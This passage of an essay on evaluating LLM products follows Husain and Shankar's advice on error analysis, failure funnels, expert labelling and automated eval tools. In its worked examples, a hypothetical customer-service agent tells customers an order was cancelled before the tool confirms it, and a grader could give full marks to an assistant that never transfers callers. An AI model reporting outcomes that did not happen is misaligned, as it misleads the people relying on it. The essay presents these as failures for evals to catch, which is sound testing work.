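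The phrase "worse than useless" goes too far, even by Husain's own account. He and Shankar suggest sorting traces by a generic score and reading those with the highest and lowest scores, because an odd score can lead to an interesting trace. They also accept measures of text similarity for testing search and retrieval. They object to treating a high score as proof that the product works. Husain supports this objection with stories from clients but gives no figures on how often generic scores diverge from what users experience.

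Generic metrics are one of the mistakes that gave Episode 60 its title. The Vanishing Gradients notes promise "10(+1)" of them but don't include a list. Together with the Vanishing Gradients event page, they identify five:

- relying on generic metrics, including hallucination scores
- letting dashboards and automation hide real errors
- adding tools when the prompt, the data or the use of domain experts needs attention
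- using LLM judges without grounding them in human judgement
- getting stuck in endless review committees

The slides for Husain's 2026 talk, *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, begin with generic metrics and unverified judges, so he evidently still considers both important. In the field guide, he calls skipping error analysis the most common mistake, so he very likely covered it in the episode.

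### Failure as a funnel

An agent that takes several steps can go wrong at any of them, and a single pass rate doesn't show where. Episode 60 also covered a method for finding where agents fail, which Bryan Bischof presented in a 2025 talk, *Failure Is A Funnel*. Bischof, a former head of AI at the data-analysis company Hex, co-wrote the 2024 O'Reilly report.

The method replaces one broad question about quality with a series of yes-or-no questions, each worth asking only if the answer to the previous one is yes. In Husain's version for a product that writes database queries, the questions are whether the query is valid, whether it runs, whether it returns relevant results, whether it matches what the user meant, and whether it solves the user's problem.

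Suppose the shop reads 200 traces in which a customer asks to cancel an order and records the first check each trace fails. The numbers are invented.

| Check | Traces reaching it | Traces passing it | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched the right customer's orders | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Chose the right order | 196 | 170 | 87% |
| Called the cancellation tool for that order | 170 | 168 | 99% |
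| Waited for the tool to confirm | 168 | 120 | 71% |
| Told the customer the true outcome | 120 | 118 | 98% |

Only 59% of the traces pass every check. The waiting step accounts for 48 failures, more than all the other steps combined. If the shop fixed that step completely and nothing else changed, about 83% would pass. It might still start with the 26 wrong orders, because they are harder to correct once the kettle has been cancelled.

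When an agent can take several routes, a two-dimensional table is more useful. In *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, part of their guide, Husain and Shankar put the last successful step in the rows and the first failed step in the columns. In their example, 12 traces fail between writing a database query and running it, and only two fail between choosing a tool and planning a calendar event. They would investigate the 12 first. But a team should also count how many traces reached each step. If 400 traces reached the step of running a query and four reached the step of planning an event, the failure rates would be 3% and 50%.

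A funnel works best when the steps come in a fixed sequence, as they did in Bischof's query-writing agent. It works less well for an agent that can correct itself. If the shop's agent picks the wrong order, asks the customer to confirm, and then switches to the right one, the funnel records a failure at the second check even though the customer got what she wanted. Husain and Shankar avoid some of this by checking whether the agent met the user's goal before they examine individual steps.

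Bischof thinks a bare pass or fail gives too little information for improving an agent. According to Vanishing Gradients' *Benchmarking AI Agents for Real Data Science* (2026), he compares it to a dinner guest who sends back a sandwich without mentioning that it has too much mustard. The cook could try all night without finding out what was wrong. Husain's approach partly meets this objection, because he wants a written critique with every verdict. The critique can explain what the reviewer disliked, and the funnel shows where the failure occurred.

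### One expert or a committee

Husain and Shankar usually want one expert to decide what counts as a failure, because one person can work quickly and apply a single standard. A committee may spend its time arguing about borderline cases, and a developer who receives three conflicting labels for a trace doesn't know what to build. If a company thinks it needs five specialists to judge one interaction, Husain and Shankar suspect that its product is meant to do too much.

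The expert may be consistently wrong. The shop's head of customer service, for example, might dislike follow-up questions and fail every trace in which the agent asks one. Her labels would be consistent, the judge would learn to copy them, and the measured agreement would be high. Nothing in the process would reveal that most customers prefer a question to a wrong cancellation. Her standards may also shift as she reads, and other experts may not share them.

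Husain's own writing supports both sides of this question. In the field guide, he praises teams that reconcile stakeholders' contradictory criteria instead of imposing a single standard. He and Shankar also accept several reviewers for large organisations and for products that serve different cultures. These reviewers label the same traces separately, measure their agreement, and discuss which part of the rubric caused each dispute. They then rewrite the rule and relabel the affected traces. If they still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason.

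A small company could use part of that process without forming a committee by having a second person label 30 of the expert's traces before seeing her verdicts. The two would then discuss only the traces they labeled differently. The second person needn't be a specialist. Husain says he often finds obvious problems in fields he doesn't know, such as chatbots that mishandle a thought split across several short text messages. The expert would still make the final decision, but she would have to explain to the second person why a polite follow-up question counts as a failure.

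## Late 2025 to 2026: Whether evals are needed and how far agents can do them

All this reading and labelling takes an expert's time, and in 2025 some developers argued that a good team could do without it. Their main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and editing software, which they said had no evals. The interviewer in *How to Master AI Evals* raised this with Husain almost at once. Husain called it a "crazy controversy", complained about hype, and said a good AI feature has to work in production, not just in a demo. But Claude Code is in production, so his answer doesn't explain how it could have succeeded without evals.

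### The case against evals

The sceptics have a reasonable case. People who build a coding agent can use it all day, so they run into its failures without sampling traces. They can release a change, see whether colleagues and customers complain, and reverse it if they do. Husain and Shankar themselves estimate that a judge for a single failure mode needs 100 to 200 labelled examples, and the product may have changed before the judge is ready. Even people who like evals can struggle to find a method that suits them. Willison (2026) described his testing tool, smevals, as his third attempt in several years.

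LangWatch, which sells eval software, accepts in *Are evals dead?* that Claude Code and many other coding agents have no evals, but denies that most other products can do without them. AI labs can train models especially well on code because a program can check the result, for instance by running tests. The makers of a coding agent therefore start with a model that someone else has already trained and tested heavily on the same kind of work. LangWatch adds that these agents are meant for any codebase. A company that wanted an agent to convert its own internal software would probably still need a few evals.

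A coding agent also tends to work for someone who can read the code and run it. The shop has none of these advantages. Its developers rarely cancel orders themselves, and a customer who reads "Your order has been cancelled" can't check the order system to see whether that's true.

In their interview on Lenny's Podcast (2025), Husain and Shankar said some people are hostile to evals because they did them badly, stopped trusting them and turned against the whole idea. That surely happens, but it's a little too convenient as a general defence, because a teacher of evals can blame any disappointing result on poor technique.

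Part of the dispute is about what counts as an eval. Husain and Shankar include human review, so an engineer who tries each new version of a coding agent and notes what goes wrong is doing evals by their definition, though perhaps not by the sceptics'. The remaining disagreement is about whether the engineer should keep those notes, count the failures and repeat the tests. Doing so may bring only a modest benefit to a small team that uses its own product every day.

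Shankar defended evals in an essay, *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*, but she accepts that some products need less rigour than others. At a minimum, she and Husain recommend that one expert spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs whenever the team makes a significant change, advice that already appeared in the August 2025 guide on hamel.dev. Lenny's Newsletter advertised a routine of 30 minutes a week after the initial setup. That is hard to reconcile with the 60 to 80% of development time that Husain and Shankar report from their own projects, but the larger figure probably includes a lot of ordinary debugging.

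They also advise teams to cut back on tests that no longer find anything. If an expensive judge passes every example, the team can retire it or run it every couple of weeks. But if a judge checks for a serious failure, such as a legal assistant disclosing confidential information, they would run it before each release even if every example always passed.

Husain and Shankar don't think better models will settle the matter in the sceptics' favour, because a team would still have to check that even a perfect model was solving the right problem. A more capable agent might wait for the cancellation tool without a reminder, but it still couldn't determine whether this shop would rather ask about an ambiguous order or cancel the more likely one.

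### Whether an agent can do the reading

Bowne-Anderson says his clients often ask whether an agent can do their error analysis. On Lenny's Podcast, Husain called this kind of hope the most common misconception about evals and said the approach doesn't work. Shankar's reason, given in Episode 57 of Vanishing Gradients, is that an agent has no information about expectations its user hasn't stated yet.

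The guide gives the example of a support agent that passes refund requests to a person, as company policy requires. Another agent checking the traces against that policy would find nothing wrong. Someone might notice how frustrating the process is for customers only after reading a few of the conversations.

This is a strong argument for having people settle the criteria, but it doesn't show that they must find every failure. Some failures don't depend on an unstated expectation. If the shop's agent announces a cancellation and the tool then returns an error, the trace contradicts the message, and another agent could spot that in thousands of traces. Even where taste matters, the expert can learn as much from a trace an agent chose for her as from one she picked at random, because she would probably find the refund conversation just as frustrating either way.

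The bigger danger is that the agent hides something by omitting or misclassifying it. Husain and Shankar describe users who keep complaining about "lag", while a model classifies their comments as general performance problems. The team then never sees how many people are waiting too long for a reply.

Some of their other limits are less convincing. They reserve root-cause analysis for people because, they say, only a human reviewer will catch something like a bug that appears when users paste data from Excel. Yet they also recommend using language models to discover that complaints about lag triple at peak hours. Both are patterns across many records, and a program that can search all of them seems more likely to find either one than a person who reads a hundred.

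### The evals skills

By early 2026, Husain and Shankar were automating parts of the process themselves. In March they released a set of "skills" that teach a coding agent how to carry out product evals (*Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, 2026, revised in August). One skill inspects a team's existing evals and lists the problems in order of severity. Others write prompts for judges, check judges against human labels, generate synthetic requests or build a page for reviewing traces.

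That same month, in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain still listed "automating too much" among five common mistakes. He said language models could write the supporting code but couldn't look at the data for a team.

The most ambitious skill, error discovery, comes close to that line. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) summarises Shankar's demonstration. The agent sorts the traces into clusters, picks some from each and shows them to a reviewer, who writes notes. After each note, the agent updates the list of failure modes and searches the earlier traces for the same problem. It then chooses what the reviewer should read next, a technique called active learning.

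This has changed their advice about how much to read. In 2025, they told teams to read at least 100 traces. The late November 2026 version of the guide still suggests a pool of about 100, but a person needs to annotate only the first 30 unaided. The agent then searches the rest for likely failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar want the first 30 annotated without the agent's help because early suggestions could bias the person's judgement.

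A rough calculation shows what a team might lose or gain by this. Suppose a failure affects 3% of traces and the person's first 30 are a random sample. The agent has to make up for the 70 traces that she no longer reads:

| What happens after the first 30 traces | Chance that she never sees the failure |
|---|---|
| The agent finds no examples of it | 40% |
| The agent searches 70 more traces and flags half of the examples | 14% |
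| She reads 70 more traces herself | 5% |
| The agent searches 1,000 more traces and flags one example in ten | 2% |

So even an agent that misses many examples can do better than a careful reader if it covers enough traces. The figures hold only if the agent has some chance of detecting each example. If it can't recognise the problem at all, as with the frustrating refunds, reading more traces won't help. She would also have to reject its false alarms, and an agent that flags 300 good traces to find three bad ones saves her little work.

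### Two tests of automated evals

On 11 July, Husain published *Do Automated Evals Work?*, which compares automated eval systems with human labels on 100 traces. His firm, Parlance Labs, hosts the study. In September he wrote that a new tool from Anthropic had found issues that other automated approaches couldn't find, which suggests that the systems in his study did poorly at finding problems.

A comparison on 100 traces can expose a bad system but can't measure very precisely how good a better one is. If 30 of the traces contained failures and a system found 24 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 63% and 90%. Using human labels as the answer key also means that a system is marked down for a false alarm when it finds a real problem that people missed, so someone needs to review the disagreements before counting them.

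The September comments come from a trial that Husain ran with Isaac Flath on a livestream (Husain, 2026, *Claude’s new auto eval tool*). Husain and Flath tried two commands that Anthropic had added to a Claude Code plugin, one for building evals and one for improving a product against them. They used conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant.

The tool first suggested several possible failures and asked them to choose one to turn into an eval. It recommended the rules for transferring a caller to a person. They hadn't read any of the conversations yet, so they couldn't tell whether transfers were a real problem or the most important one. They accepted the recommendation anyway, because they thought a typical user would.

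Claude's suggestion may well have been sensible, since failed handoffs were among the three largest groups of problems at Nurture Boss, another company with a leasing assistant. But Husain has written publicly about that case for more than a year, so Claude might have known about it from its training. Its first suggestion could be much worse for a less familiar product.

The review process was poor. The tool put long conversations into text files and asked the two men to skim them and type any corrections into a separate chat. Later it showed them only the total for each label and asked whether they would have scored any case differently, which they couldn't answer without seeing the cases. They eventually had Claude build a web page for reviewing the conversations.

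Husain also objected to the grader because it combined four checks:

- whether the assistant asked the caller to confirm exactly once
- whether it said anything between the caller's consent and the transfer
- whether it spoke during or after the transfer
- whether it talked about its own tools, for example by saying that it was "triggering" a transfer

The first check used an LLM judge and the other three used code. A call passed only if it passed all four. If each check had a 95% pass rate and the failures were independent, the combined rate would be 81%, and the team couldn't tell from that number which rule to work on. Husain uses a combined pass rate when a company wants one number, but he reports the separate results underneath.

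He also gives too little attention to how the grader handled calls that should not lead to a transfer. The assistant passed these as long as it didn't make one, so an assistant that never transferred anyone would get full marks on all of them. If they made up 80% of the test set, it would score 80% overall while failing every caller who needed a person. The team should report scores for the two kinds of call separately.

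Despite these faults, the tool was good at finding problems, including issues with handoffs, formatting and the voice agent. Although Husain had written in March that language models couldn't look at the data for you, he called this the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that looks for issues in roughly one go. He still advised readers to hold off, partly because he was already happy with the skills he and Shankar had made. The plugin's author told him he would update it in response to the criticism.

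This was one informal trial on one product, and Husain was comparing the tool with something of his own. He doesn't report how many problems the tool missed or how many of its suggestions were wrong. But his praise carries some weight because it goes against his usual position. The faults he found were also mostly in the order of the steps and the screen design, which a software company can fix fairly quickly.

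### Decision models

Teams can also reduce the work by using a cheaper judge. On 20 October, Husain published an article on using decision models for evals. These models choose between options, such as pass and fail, instead of writing out an answer. In their guide, he and Shankar discuss Jev, a general-purpose classifier from the company TypeSafe, and advise teams to validate it like any other judge.

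Husain and Shankar see the main advantage in prompt tuning, where a program tries many versions of a judge's instructions and keeps those that agree best with the labels. This can take hundreds or thousands of runs. But the savings may not matter much to a small company. Suppose the shop has 200 labelled traces, uses 90 of them for tuning and tries 50 versions of the prompt. That makes 4,500 verdicts, or $45 at a hypothetical one cent each. If the head of customer service needs three minutes per trace, labelling all 200 takes her ten hours. A cheap classifier makes more difference when a team wants a verdict on every conversation, or needs one before the reply reaches the customer.

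Automatic tuning also makes a separate test set more important, because the best of 50 equally good prompts could look several points better than average on 90 traces by luck. Husain and Shankar recommend reading some of the disagreements before tuning, because the judge may be missing part of the trace or the label may be wrong, and new instructions can't fix either problem.

Bischof's complaint about bare pass-or-fail verdicts also applies when an agent is improving the product, because an agent told only that 48 cancellations failed has to guess why.

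### How they now divide the work

By late November 2026, Husain and Shankar were giving agents a part in almost every step but still wanted a person to make or check the decisions.

| Task | What the agent can do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing traces | Cluster them and pick a varied sample | Keep some random traces in every batch |
| First notes | Nothing | Annotate at least 30 traces |
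| Finding more failures | Search for likely examples | Accept or reject each one |
| Grouping the notes | Propose failure modes | Correct the groups |
| Labels for testing a judge | Suggest labels | Check every label by hand |
| Improving a judge's prompt | Try changes and measure agreement | Define the failure and set aside a final test |

The weak point is the step where the expert accepts or rejects the agent's suggestions. After the first 30 traces, she mostly responds to what the agent has already suggested, which could sway her, as the judge's verdicts may have swayed the expert at Honeycomb. She may also tire of rejecting suggestions and start accepting them without much scrutiny.

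The expert can use the random traces to check this if she reads them without seeing the agent's opinion. The shop could mix 30 traces that the agent had not flagged with a few that it had, without telling her which are which. Any failure she finds among the 30 is one the agent missed. If she finds none, the failure rate among unflagged traces could still be as high as about 10%, so she would have to read many more to check for something like leaked addresses.
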